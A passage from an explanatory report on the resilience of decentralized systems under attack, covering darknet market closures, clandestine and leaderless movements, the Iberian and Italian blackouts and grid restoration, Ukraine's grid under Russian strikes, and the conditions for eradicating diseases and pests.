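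The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a summary of the newer research, presents that research as an explanation of why real networks survive crackdowns. However, the arrests and recoveries in *The Paradox of Intervention* are simulated. The settings that best matched the police data also make members' decisions very random, and with that much randomness the model has only one stable state. A simulated network therefore tends to return to that state after almost any single disruption.

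Van Elteren and colleagues give the real example of a 2020 operation against users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, which led to more than 800 arrests. Within months, Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets rebounded to record levels. Large seizures are ambiguous, since police may have become better at finding drugs. New traffickers may also have replaced the ones in prison, in which case the trade recovered but the networks did not. Price similarly found that removing cartel bosses did little to reduce the flow of drugs.

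### Drug markets that close and reopen elsewhere

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through special software, where vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods. They often close without warning because police seize them or the operators disappear with their customers' money (an "exit scam"). ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, studied 24 closures between 2011 and 2019, nine caused by police raids and twelve by exit scams. They traced 133 million payments in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public, and grouped the addresses that probably belonged to the same user.

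| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time until total trade on all markets recovered | 9 days on average, median 3 days |
| Regular users active on another market five days after a closure | 85% of the number expected without a closure |
| Moving users who chose the same new market in the first week | 66% on average |
| Median value of all trade by users who moved | $3,883 |
| Median value of all trade by users who did not | $387 |

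Trade recovered after the closures even though some people stopped trading, because those who left were mostly small customers. The markets themselves were much less durable, as only seven of the 31 in the study were still open in 2019. The method also can't distinguish trade that stopped from trade that moved to Monero, a currency designed to hide payments.

Two-thirds of the moving users went to the same place without being told to. They usually chose the market that already had the most trade, since buyers want to be where the vendors are. A leaderless population can thus agree on a destination within days, but this creates a new hub for the police to attack. Police exploited this in 2017, when they closed AlphaBay, then the largest market. Many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over and were running to collect evidence. The migration continued even after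 this trap. According to *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019), activity on forums about a third site, Dream Market, peaked a week after the police closed Hansa.

The same thing happened more quickly in June 2025, when European police closed Archetyp and arrested its creator and seven others. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) reports that Archetyp had about 3,200 vendors, over 600,000 users and drug sales of at least €250 million. Fares, in *An archetypal drug market*, describes how vendors reappeared on forums within hours. They used digital signatures to prove they were the same sellers, which let them keep their reputations with buyers. Many moved to another market, Abacus, but the influx caused outages there, and within weeks Abacus vanished too, apparently in an exit scam.

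Fares relies on users' posts, so her account is good evidence that vendors regrouped quickly, but not of how much they sold afterwards. It also shows that their recovery depended on a single forum, Dread, where most of the displaced users first went to find each other again. Such a forum handles no sales, so it might not appear on a map of the drug trade, yet losing it could make the next recovery much slower. Fares recommends that police concentrate on these tools for regrouping instead of on one market after another.

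Police have also begun to pursue the users of closed markets. In May 2025 they announced 270 arrests in Operation RapTor, using evidence from earlier closures (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*). Its successor, Operation TorNado, ran until October 2026 and led to 354 arrests and the seizure of 5.7 metric tons of drugs (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*). Its investigators were looking for people who had used five closed markets, including Archetyp (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*).

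Even if all 354 had been Archetyp vendors, they would have been only 11% of its vendors, and police took almost a year and a half to arrest them. New vendors probably appear faster than that, and in the regrowth models a target survives unless its parts are removed faster than they are replaced. But the arrests show that moving to a new market does not make users safe, because police may have the old market's records.

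*Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examined Brazilian police raids on a forum where users shared child sexual abuse material. Only 7.4% of the users shared relevant content, and police would have had to target about 60% of these users to break up the network completely. The arrests damaged the network's connections about as much as removing users at random would have.

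In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on a darknet market with 7,295 users. Removing the users who held the network together was effective if the attack was large. An attack that could reach only a small part of the market deterred more sales by removing many poorly connected users or by flooding the market with misleading signals, which is an attack on trust.

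### Networks that fell apart

Not every network recovers. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), by the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, includes the case of a drug-importing network in Montreal. For two years police seized its shipments but let it keep operating so they could gather evidence. The traffickers blamed each other for the losses and took ever greater risks to make up for them, instead of working out how the police were finding the drugs. The network eventually collapsed, but the police were preparing to dismantle it anyway, so the case is better evidence that the traffickers failed to learn than that distrust alone destroyed them.

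Another case is the network that killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in October 1981. Several Islamist groups had agreed the year before to coordinate, but they disagreed about whether to stage a coup or wait for a popular uprising. To prevent leaks, the plotters told some local leaders about the assassination only hours in advance, so those leaders were not ready for the insurrection that followed. The government crushed it within days and put more than 300 members on trial, and the network split into rival groups. The alliance never recovered, although one Egyptian Islamist group, Gama'a al-Islamiyya, was still fighting the government in the 1990s.

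Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones also explain why clandestine networks may replace members slowly. Without courts or superiors to settle disputes, members have to trust each other, so they mostly recruit friends and relatives. In one sample of recruits to the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing group, 70% already had at least one friend in the organization. Other Italian groups let local leaders recruit freely and grew faster, but the state infiltrated them thoroughly, and many became more centralized in response. Darknet vendors avoid this problem because a buyer needs to trust only a signature and a record of past sales, which may be why darknet markets recover in days while a network built on kinship can take years.

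### Why secrecy makes coordination harder

Members of a hidden group are safer if they have few contacts, but the group can coordinate better if they have many. Suppose a captured member has a 20% chance of leading police to each of their other contacts. If everyone has ten contacts, each arrest after the first leads to an average of 1.8 more, and the arrests can spread through the whole network. If everyone has two, each leads to an average of only 0.2 more, and the arrests soon stop.

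The safer network is much worse at passing on messages. If 100 members with two contacts each form a ring, a message needs 50 handovers to reach the farthest member. With ten contacts each, about three may be enough. If 2% of handovers fail, the message arrives 94% of the time in the well-connected network but only 36% of the time in the ring. Members of the ring are also likely to receive it much later, when the situation may have changed.

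Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones give the example of the Front de libération du Québec, a separatist group made up of loosely linked cells of friends and relatives. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. A second cell, which apparently did not know the plan, kidnapped Pierre Laporte, the province's labor minister. The first cell announced that the group would release both men if the authorities met two of its demands, but the second insisted on all of them. Although the cells were not feuding and each could act alone, neither could make an offer that the other would honor. Laporte's captors killed him, and the movement lost its popular support.

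German anarchists in the 1880s struggled to correct mistakes they could see. Police kept arresting the couriers who smuggled in their banned newspaper, so one anarchist in London proposed that a small committee of trusted members take over the smuggling. Rival leaders thought a single distribution center would be easier to attack. Both arguments had merit, but nobody had the authority to choose between them, so the arrests continued.

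Al-Qaeda is their most important example. Its leaders closely supervised the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it had a safe base in Afghanistan. After losing that base, it became more dispersed, and local groups began acting on their own. Only one member of the cell that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 had experience or training-camp instruction. Three of the cell's thirteen bombs failed to explode, and police used evidence from one of them to make arrests within days. The attack still killed over 190 people, so amateurs without central direction can do enormous harm, but the cell could not survive its first major operation and build on it.

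The comparison has weaknesses. Al-Qaeda lost its territory and training camps at the same time as its hierarchy, so its decline cannot be attributed to structure alone. The sources also classify groups differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones treat the Palestine Liberation Organization as a network and blame its infighting on the lack of central authority, whereas Rowlands and Kilberg use it as their example of a bureaucracy. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones's account of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian militant group, illustrates the risks of both loose networks and hierarchies that depend on one man. The group was unified under a dominant leader but split into factions after he died in 1999.

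### Movements with many leaders and with hidden ones

Protest movements need less secrecy, and some researchers think a loose structure suits them well. In *People, Power, Change* (1970), the anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine described the Pentecostal and Black Power movements in the United States as many separate groups that kept dividing and multiplying. Each movement had many leaders, none of whom could command all of it. Friendships, traveling speakers, shared beliefs and common opponents held the groups together. Gerlach and Hine argued that this structure helped the movements survive because other groups could carry on if the authorities suppressed one group or a tactic failed, and because rivalry between leaders produced new ideas.

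Gerlach and Hine describe these movements as having many leaders rather than none, which may matter a great deal when an attacker starts removing people. But they studied growing movements, and a movement can grow for years without achieving anything that requires its parts to agree.

Jo Freeman, an American feminist, doubted that a group could do without leaders. Her essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, criticized women's groups that rejected formal structure. In her experience, circles of friends ended up making the decisions. The other members did not know how these circles decided and could not vote them out, because the circles did not officially exist. When a movement chose no spokespeople, journalists picked some, and other members resented them.

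Freeman accepted that unstructured groups could work if they were small, had a specific task and had like-minded members who talked to each other constantly. She thought such groups were good at getting women to talk about their lives but poor at political campaigns. Her argument rests on personal observation, but it implies that a supposedly leaderless group may depend on leaders. Because such a group does not admit to having leaders, it has no procedure for replacing those it loses in an attack.

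### Fast mobilization and falling success rates

Social media made it possible to gather a huge crowd quickly with little organization. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that protesters who gather this way don't develop the skills that slower organizing builds. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington learned to make decisions together and settle disputes while they spent months arranging transport, food and speakers. The protesters who occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 gathered within days. When the Turkish government offered talks, the protesters had no accepted way to choose representatives or decide whether an offer was good enough.

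Tufekci calls the usual result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating its first successful tactic because it cannot agree on another. She also argues that a government learns less from a crowd that formed in days than from one that took months to organize, because the second is better evidence that its organizers can also run a strike or win an election.

Statistics in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) seem to fit this argument. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and colleagues counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, it has been below 34%, and the rate for violent campaigns has fallen to 8%.

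Chenoweth considers several explanations based on the movements' surroundings, including stronger regimes, governments that have learned from earlier uprisings, and weaker American support for democracy. None of these persuades Chenoweth as much as four changes in the movements themselves:

- They have become smaller. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% since 2010.
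- They rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation, which take more planning.
- They organize online, which brings out crowds quickly but does not build organizations that can plan and negotiate, and which makes surveillance easier.
- More than half now have violent fringes, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

Leaderlessness could contribute to all four, since it is harder to plan a strike or restrain violent supporters when nobody is in charge. But these figures do not compare movements with and without leaders, so they cannot show how much of the decline leaderlessness caused. Chenoweth's emphasis has also changed. An earlier explanation, reported in Waging Nonviolence (2017), stressed that governments had become more skillful at keeping elites loyal and at infiltrating and dividing their opponents. The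 two explanations partly overlap, because a movement that anyone can join and nobody supervises is easier to infiltrate.

Armed campaigns have also become less successful, which is another reason for caution. Most of them have commanders, so leaderlessness can hardly explain their decline, and governments may have become harder to overthrow by any means. This comparison is not conclusive either, because armed campaigns have been doing worse since the 1970s, including in decades when nonviolent ones were doing well.

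The decline may also partly reflect how easy it has become to start a campaign. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, up from the previous record of 60 in the 2000s. A one-third success rate in the 2010s would mean about 32 successes, compared with 24 to 39 in the 2000s, when the rate was between 40% and 65%. The number of successes may therefore have hardly changed, while many weaker campaigns that would once never have started now count as failures. If so, loose organization lowers the success rate more by adding attempts than by causing the failure of movements that would otherwise have won.

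### When Egypt cut communications

On January 28, 2011, after three days of protests, the Egyptian government shut down the internet and cell phone networks across the country. Protests broke out in many more places that day, although the shutdown should have paralyzed the protesters if they had needed these networks to coordinate. Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped cause this spread.

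According to CBS News, he proposes three mechanisms. The shutdown affected people who had taken no interest in the protests, it forced Egyptians to go outside to find relatives or learn what was happening, and it dispersed the protests, because people who could not follow events in Tahrir Square gathered closer to home. Police found many small protests harder to contain than one large one.

His theory is that people join a protest when enough of those they know have joined. Suppose someone will join once a quarter of their contacts have. If one of their ten contacts is protesting, they stay at home. If a shutdown leaves them in touch with only three neighbors, including the protester, the share rises from 10% to 33% and they join. If the protester is among the seven lost contacts, the share falls to zero and they stay at home. Cutting links can therefore spread a protest, provided that committed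 protesters are scattered widely enough.

The timing makes the evidence hard to interpret. January 28 was a Friday, and activists had already called for large protests after midday prayers. The government presumably cut communications because it expected these protests, so they might have spread that day anyway. Large protests also continued after the government restored the internet on February 2, until Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11, and these later protests clearly had causes other than the shutdown.

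The case is still good evidence that a movement can survive the loss of its main means of communication. The protesters had a simple demand, an agreed day, and mosques and squares where they knew others would gather, so they needed few messages. But when Mubarak left, the army took power. Agreeing on a replacement required far more communication than agreeing that he should go.

### Leaderless protests in 2025 and 2026

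In 2025, young protesters in several countries organized online without a recognized leader. The results ranged from the fall of a government within two days to complete suppression. Two earlier movements, in Bangladesh and Hong Kong, are useful for comparison.

| Protests | Organization | Government's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, September 2025 | Online groups, no overall leader | Police killed 19 people on the first day | Prime minister resigned the next day |
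| Madagascar, September–October 2025 | Online groups, no overall leader | Repression, until an army unit changed sides | President fled and a colonel took power |
| Morocco, September–October 2025 | Anonymous online group | Mass arrests and promises of more social spending | Government stayed in office |
| Iran, December 2025–January 2026 | Many local protests, with some calls from exiles | Internet shutdown and the killing of thousands | Suppression |
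| Bangladesh, 2024 | Many named student coordinators | Hundreds killed, coordinators detained | Prime minister fled |
| Hong Kong, 2019–2020 | Online forums and votes, no overall leader | Arrests, withdrawal of the disputed bill, then a national security law | Suppression after a partial success |

In Nepal, a ban on 26 social media platforms set off protests that were also about corruption. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned as crowds burned government buildings, and the army took control of the streets. The army then needed someone to negotiate with. Thousands of protesters debated possible interim leaders on Discord, an online chat service, and favored Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. After talks between the army, the president and representatives of the protesters, Karki took office on September 12.

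This is the strongest recent evidence that a leaderless movement can make a collective choice quickly, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The old government had already fallen, the army was willing to talk, and the protesters had to agree on only one person for a temporary job. Much as Freeman would have expected, the movement was also less leaderless than it looked, because the youth organization Hami Nepal ran the main Discord server. In Madagascar, where protests over water and power cuts also brought down the government, soldiers chose the new leader, and protesters soon complained that he had not consulted them about his choice of prime minister.

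The security forces' actions seem to explain the difference between Nepal and Iran better than how the protesters were organized. Iranian forces kept firing, and few if any changed sides. Iran cut off the internet, as Egypt had, but Iran's shutdown coincided with mass killing and made the killing harder for the outside world to see. Dispersed protests are hard to police, but dispersal offers little protection once a government is willing to shoot people in every town.

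Bangladesh is the clearest test of what happens when a government captures a movement's leaders. In July 2024, police detained six prominent student coordinators, who then issued a statement calling off the protests. Other coordinators said the police had forced the detainees to make the statement, and they continued the protests. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on August 5. Some of the coordinators then helped choose an interim government and joined it. The movement had enough leaders to continue after losing several, and those who remained were well enough known to negotiate. This supports Gerlach and Hine's case for having many leaders rather than none.

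Hong Kong is a partial exception to Tufekci's argument. Protesters there constantly changed tactics, moving between marches, blockades and brief gatherings that broke up before police arrived, and they often decided by online vote. In Chenoweth's account, the movement also helped pro-democracy parties win local elections in November 2019. But the protesters insisted on all five of their demands. When the government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests, nobody could accept a compromise and end them, though Beijing may well not have honored one.

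### Which abilities survive dispersal

Dispersal affects the four parts of strategic capacity differently.

| Ability | What dispersed groups usually keep | What they usually lose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a common goal | Agreement on what to reject, or on an obvious choice | Deciding between rival plans and setting priorities |
| Concentrating effort | Gathering quickly at an obvious time or place | Holding people in reserve, filling unpopular jobs, following a plan for months |
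| Changing course | Trying new tactics locally and copying those that work | Making everyone switch or stop |
| Making binding agreements | Separate deals by individual groups | Promises on behalf of the whole |

Dispersed groups mostly keep the ability to do things that people can coordinate by guessing what others will do. Darknet users can all move to the biggest market, and Egyptians could all go to the nearest square after prayers, without anyone giving an order. These groups struggle when different people have to do different things in a particular order, or when some must give up what they want for the group. Each Quebec cell could carry out a kidnapping, but the cells could not agree on terms for ending it.

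Dispersed groups find it especially difficult to stop fighting, because one faction can break a ceasefire that all the others want. Such a group may be unable to surrender even when most of its members would prefer to. An attacker who wants a settlement may therefore find it a worse opponent than a hierarchy, but an attacker who wants only to prevent a coordinated response may benefit from the group's difficulty acting together.

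Groups can recover some of these abilities by giving a few people authority for a limited time. The Mapuche elected war leaders for a campaign, and Nepal's protesters settled on a head of government within days. This worked only because members could still communicate and were willing to accept the result, and an attacker may be able to disrupt both.

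## Breakdown and repair of power, communication and transport systems

Nepal's protesters could settle on a leader within days because their phones worked. Phones need electricity, as do trains, water pumps and card payments, so people with many independent leaders may still depend on the same few grids. After large blackouts, investigators work out what failed and when, often to a fraction of a second, and how engineers restored the supply. Their reports help to check the network models, which leave out most of what people do in response to a failure.

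### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, a total blackout left more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal without power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated for almost a year. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the panel's 472-page final report. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the panel's main findings.

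The central problem was voltage, roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. If it rises too high, automatic devices disconnect power plants to protect them. Power lines that carry little electricity raise the voltage, and plants can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when they produced less electricity, they also did less to hold the voltage down.

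In the half hour before the collapse, operators twice had to calm oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports and reconnected some lines. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. The failure then took less than 90 seconds:

1. From 12:32:00, several plants reduced their output, and the voltage began to rise.
2. At 12:32:57, a protective device cut off plants producing 355 megawatts. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
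3. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnected, and each loss raised the voltage for those that remained.
4. At 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the main lines to France disconnected.
5. By 12:33:24, both countries were without power.

The plants that stopped or cut back before the grids fell out of step had supplied about 2,500 megawatts. Digital Substation puts the demand that Spain lost at 25,638 megawatts, about ten times as much. The panel found no single cause. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators also had equipment in reserve that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually and ran out of time.

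Both countries had automatic systems that disconnect customers when there is too little generation, and these worked as designed. But a lack of generation was not the original problem. According to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), disconnecting customers may have made things worse, because the lines then carried less electricity and the voltage rose further. The report also describes a voltage surge six days earlier that disconnected some generators and industrial customers, after which the grid recovered. This fits Valdez and colleagues' warning that surviving earlier losses is limited evidence of safety.

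Once the lines to France had disconnected, the cascade went almost no further. A small part of southwestern France had a brief outage, but the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance. The Balearic Islands lost the cable that had been bringing them 96.5 megawatts from the mainland, but their own power stations made up the difference and nobody there lost power. The basic model of interdependent networks doesn't include the possibility that part of a network keeps working after being cut off. In Portugal, no generators had disconnected before 12:33:18, but the grid collapsed seconds later because of a failure that began in Spain.

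### What the blackout stopped

Trains stopped, some between stations, and traffic lights went out. Many shops could not accept cards, so people without cash had trouble buying food. Mobile phone masts ran on batteries at first, and service got worse as these drained. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports at least seven deaths in Spain, including three members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, probably from a faulty generator.

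Even so, the blackout did not paralyze the government. La Moncloa's *Electricity crisis* (2025), a statement from the Spanish prime minister's office, reports that the National Security Council was due to meet again the next day, and that the cabinet would then take up measures it had postponed. But the outage lasted less than a day and no enemy was exploiting it, so it only mildly tested the state's ability to make decisions.

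### The Italian blackout and its telephones

The official inquiry into the Italian blackout of September 28, 2003, gives little support for the idea that power and communication failures made each other worse, though researchers often use the blackout as an example of this. The inquiry's findings are in the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

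At 3:01 a.m., electricity jumped from a Swiss power line to a tree, and the line shut down. Much of its load moved to a second line, which could carry it for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators did not know about this limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, they telephoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. The reduction took another ten minutes and was not enough. At 3:25 the second line, which had probably sagged as it heated up, also touched a tree and failed. Within 12 seconds, Italy had lost its connections to the rest of the European grid, which had been supplying about a quarter of its electricity. Automatic systems then failed to disconnect enough customers to balance supply and demand, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation (Berizzi, 2004, *The Italian 2003 blackout*).

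The inquiry does not list a breakdown of communications among its four main reasons for the blackout. The telephone worked, but the operators did not understand how urgent the situation was, and the Swiss asked for too little. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs, and the investigators concluded that the right response was to stop those pumps. The JRC, the European Commission's research center, compared several blackouts from 2003 and found that a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, can have enormous effects if other things are already going wrong.

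This supports the view of Korkali and colleagues that communication failures prolonged the Italian blackout but did not enlarge it. The timing in Spain and Portugal suggests the same, because their grids collapsed in less than two minutes, before most backup batteries could have run down. In both blackouts, the loss of power damaged communications much more than communication failures damaged the grid, at least until engineers tried to restart it.

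### Why a dead grid is hard to restart

Restoring the grids in Spain and Portugal took about 500 times as long as their collapse, even though the equipment was largely intact. A large power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any, and it normally draws this from the grid. Starting one without outside power is called a *black start*. Hydroelectric plants are best suited to this because they need little more than flowing water and a small backup supply.

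Engineers use such a plant to create an *island*, a small grid that runs separately from the rest. They supply other power stations from it and reconnect customers in blocks. Each block must match what the island can generate at that moment, or the island may collapse. When two islands are stable and in step with each other, engineers join them. The Spanish government's inquiry and PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout* give the main steps:

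| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 p.m. | Power from France reaches Spain |
| 1:04 p.m. | Power from Morocco reaches Spain |
| 2:46 p.m. | All Spanish nuclear power stations have a secure outside supply for their own equipment |
| 3:14 p.m. | The first fuel-burning or nuclear unit in Spain reconnects |
| 4:11 p.m. | Portugal has its first island |
| 6:36 p.m. | Power from Spain reaches Portugal |
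| 10:30–11:32 p.m. | About half of Spanish demand has power again (the inquiry gives both times) |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 4 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 7 a.m. | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power again |

Attempts to restart from local plants failed in at least six areas of Spain, and engineers had to bring in power from neighboring areas. Some black-start plants were difficult to start. The national grid operators could still talk to each other, but voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations, which slowed the restoration. Danziger and Barabási modeled this circular dependence between power and communication. In Spain and Portugal it caused delay rather than permanent collapse, because enough of the communication system had backup power.

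Thousands of small, independent solar plants also made recovery harder. Operators had to balance supply and demand within each island, but they could not see or control many of the plants, and the plants' changing output made some islands unstable.

Islanding can also prevent a blackout if it happens early enough, as in the Balearics. A power station can do something similar by disconnecting from a failing grid and running at low output to supply only itself. It can then help restart other stations. In Italy, where the last customers waited more than 18 hours for power, the inquiry concluded that the outage might have been shorter if more stations had managed this or been able to perform a black start.

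Batteries keep telephones and control rooms working while engineers do all this. The expert panel recommends that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup for voice communications, independent of public networks. That would have covered nearly all of the 2025 blackout, but an outage lasting weeks would also require recharging the batteries or delivering fuel.

Manual operation helps if the computers fail but the equipment survives. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by operating switches by hand at the substations. But this method is slow for a whole country. Restarting the Italian grid took more than 3,600 switching operations in 13 and a half hours, about one every 14 seconds. Without remote control, crews would have had to travel between 245 substations while traffic lights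 were out and phones were failing.

### Ukraine's grid under repeated attack

Russia has launched a new campaign against Ukraine's electricity, heating and gas every autumn since 2022, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). Ukraine therefore has to make repairs that later attacks may undo, a problem the Spanish and Italian engineers did not have. The equations for populations under attack describe this situation, in which regrowth competes with removal.

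On November 23, 2022, one of the first large Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid nearly caused it to collapse completely. Most of the country lost power, and all its nuclear power stations disconnected from the grid. Operators were reconnecting the stations by the next day, which shows that a country can restart much of its grid even during a war.

Recovery takes much longer when equipment is destroyed. In June 2024, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russian attacks had knocked out 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Ukraine has since repaired some of its plants and lost others again. The government keeps much of its wartime energy data secret, so outsiders cannot calculate whether Ukraine is repairing capacity faster than Russia destroys it.

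Reports from late 2026 suggest that repair crews are struggling to keep up. After an attack on October 13, Zelenskyy said that 26 energy sites were significantly damaged and at least 600,000 people had no power. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the grid operator extended scheduled outages to most regions on December 4. The energy minister accused Russia of targeting repair crews, which slows recovery even if an attack destroys nothing else. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) adds that repeated strikes have damaged equipment before crews could finish repairing it.

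h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports that crews restored power to almost 15 million customers in November, an average of about half a million a day. The total presumably counts many customers more than once, since a household that loses power four times needs four restorations. It is therefore good evidence that crews can still make repairs, but not that the grid is improving.

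Ukraine has also relied on other countries for electricity and equipment. Its grid joined the continental European one in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion began. By the end of 2024 it could import up to 2,100 megawatts, which would replace less than a quarter of the capacity Zelenskyy had said was lost. Other countries have sent transformers and generators, and Lithuania sent the parts of an entire dismantled power station. These donations matter because large transformers can take a year or more to make.

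Small generators are the other main response. After the October attack, the head of the grid operator advised businesses and households to get their own power sources. Many small units are harder to destroy than a few large power stations, and unlike most rooftop solar panels in Spain, they can run without the grid. But they need fuel and cannot replace the supply to heavy industry. Preparations are also slow. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported on September 1 that Ukraine's winter plans were only 47% complete.

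Ukraine is the best evidence that a modern society can keep functioning through years of attacks on its power supply. Its government still makes decisions and its army still fights, although civilians endure long outages that also threaten their heating and water. But Russia's attacks are far from total, because Russia has a limited number of missiles and drones, Ukraine shoots many of them down, and the countries that supply Ukraine's replacement equipment are not under the same attack.

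### Recovery without help from outside

According to the Spanish government's inquiry, power from France and Morocco was essential for restoring supply quickly. It arrived from France within 11 minutes and from Morocco within 31, and engineers used it to start three of the main electrical islands. The order in which Italy recovered suggests that its neighbors helped there too. Nearly all of the north, which borders the rest of the European grid, had power before 8 a.m., central Italy around noon, the rest of the mainland at 5 p.m. and Sicily at 9:40 p.m.

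Portugal is the best indication of what a country can do alone. It had no outside power for the first six hours. Its grid operator requested the first black start two minutes after the collapse, but the first island was ready only at 4:11 p.m. and the second at 5:26. Portugal could probably have restored the rest of its grid from these islands, though more slowly than it did with help from Spain. But its power stations were undamaged and fuel was available.

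A single cascade of the kind seen in Spain or Italy could not black out the whole world, because the continents do not share one grid. Many grids would have to fail separately at about the same time. A common cause might produce such a failure, as happened with computers on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world and grounded thousands of flights. Computers far apart failed together because they all ran the same software. Technicians had to repair many by hand, but most organizations recovered within days. They had electricity, working telephones and a supplier that quickly explained how to fix the problem.

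No blackout has tested how grids would recover from a worldwide failure. Recorded cascades have been limited in area, and grids that failed by accident have usually recovered within a day or so, in large part because their neighbors still had power. In a worldwide failure, grids could not draw power from one another, and no undamaged country could send transformers or fuel. Engineers would have to begin by restoring power in local islands, as Portugal did, and many of their first attempts might fail. If their batteries ran out before they had restored communications and fuel deliveries, recovery could take far longer than inquiries into past blackouts suggest, even if most power stations were intact.

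## Eradication campaigns against diseases and invasive species

Unlike power grids, which people repair, viruses and rats recover from attacks by reproducing, and they need no leaders, headquarters or plans to do it. Having no center is still not enough to guarantee that they survive a determined attack. People have eradicated two diseases, smallpox and the cattle plague rinderpest, and have cleared rats, goats and other animals from hundreds of islands. Many other campaigns have failed, some because of a few survivors.

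Disease specialists usually reserve *eradication* for the whole world. They call the same result in one country or region *elimination*, which is easier to reverse. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the terms, quotes a 1982 conference report that describes elimination as "reversible by importation". Pest controllers use *eradication* even for removing a pest from a single island.

### Conditions for success

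The usual checklist for pests goes back to work such as Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests*, which two Australian government scientists wrote in the 1990s to help managers choose between eradicating a pest and controlling it forever. Four conditions matter most here:

- *Removal is faster than replacement at every population density.* A campaign may kill rats faster than they breed while they are common, yet fail because the last few take too long to find.
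- *None can come in from outside.*
- *Every individual that can breed is at risk.* If one rat in a thousand refuses a bait, a second round of the same bait may not kill it either.
- *The attacker can detect the pest when few remain.*

Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, has expanded the list to seven rules and considers three of them critical, including that every animal must be at risk and that killing must outpace breeding. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* applies the rule about outpacing breeding to plants. Weed eradication often fails to meet this rule because seeds can lie in the soil for years, out of reach of whatever killed the parent plant.

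In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle lists three signs that a disease can be eradicated. There must be an effective intervention, such as a vaccine, and a practical way to diagnose the infection. The pathogen must also need humans to complete its life cycle, because otherwise it can survive in animals and infect people again.

### The immunity threshold

The share of people a vaccination campaign must reach depends on how contagious the disease is. Let R be the number of people one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only R(1 − p) people, as *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of elimination campaigns, sets out. The disease declines if that number is below one, so the share of immune people must be greater than

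1 − 1/R

Estimates of R for smallpox center on about 5, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Measles has an R of about 15, so its threshold is 93%. In parts of Africa, estimates of R for malaria exceed 100, so a malaria vaccine would have to protect more than 99% of people there if health workers had no other tools.

Campaigns that barely pass the threshold are very slow. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of smallpox. If 90% of people are immune, each case infects 0.5 others, and fewer than one case is left after ten rounds of infection, or about five months. If 82% are immune, each case infects 0.9 others, and the same decline takes 66 rounds, or nearly three years.

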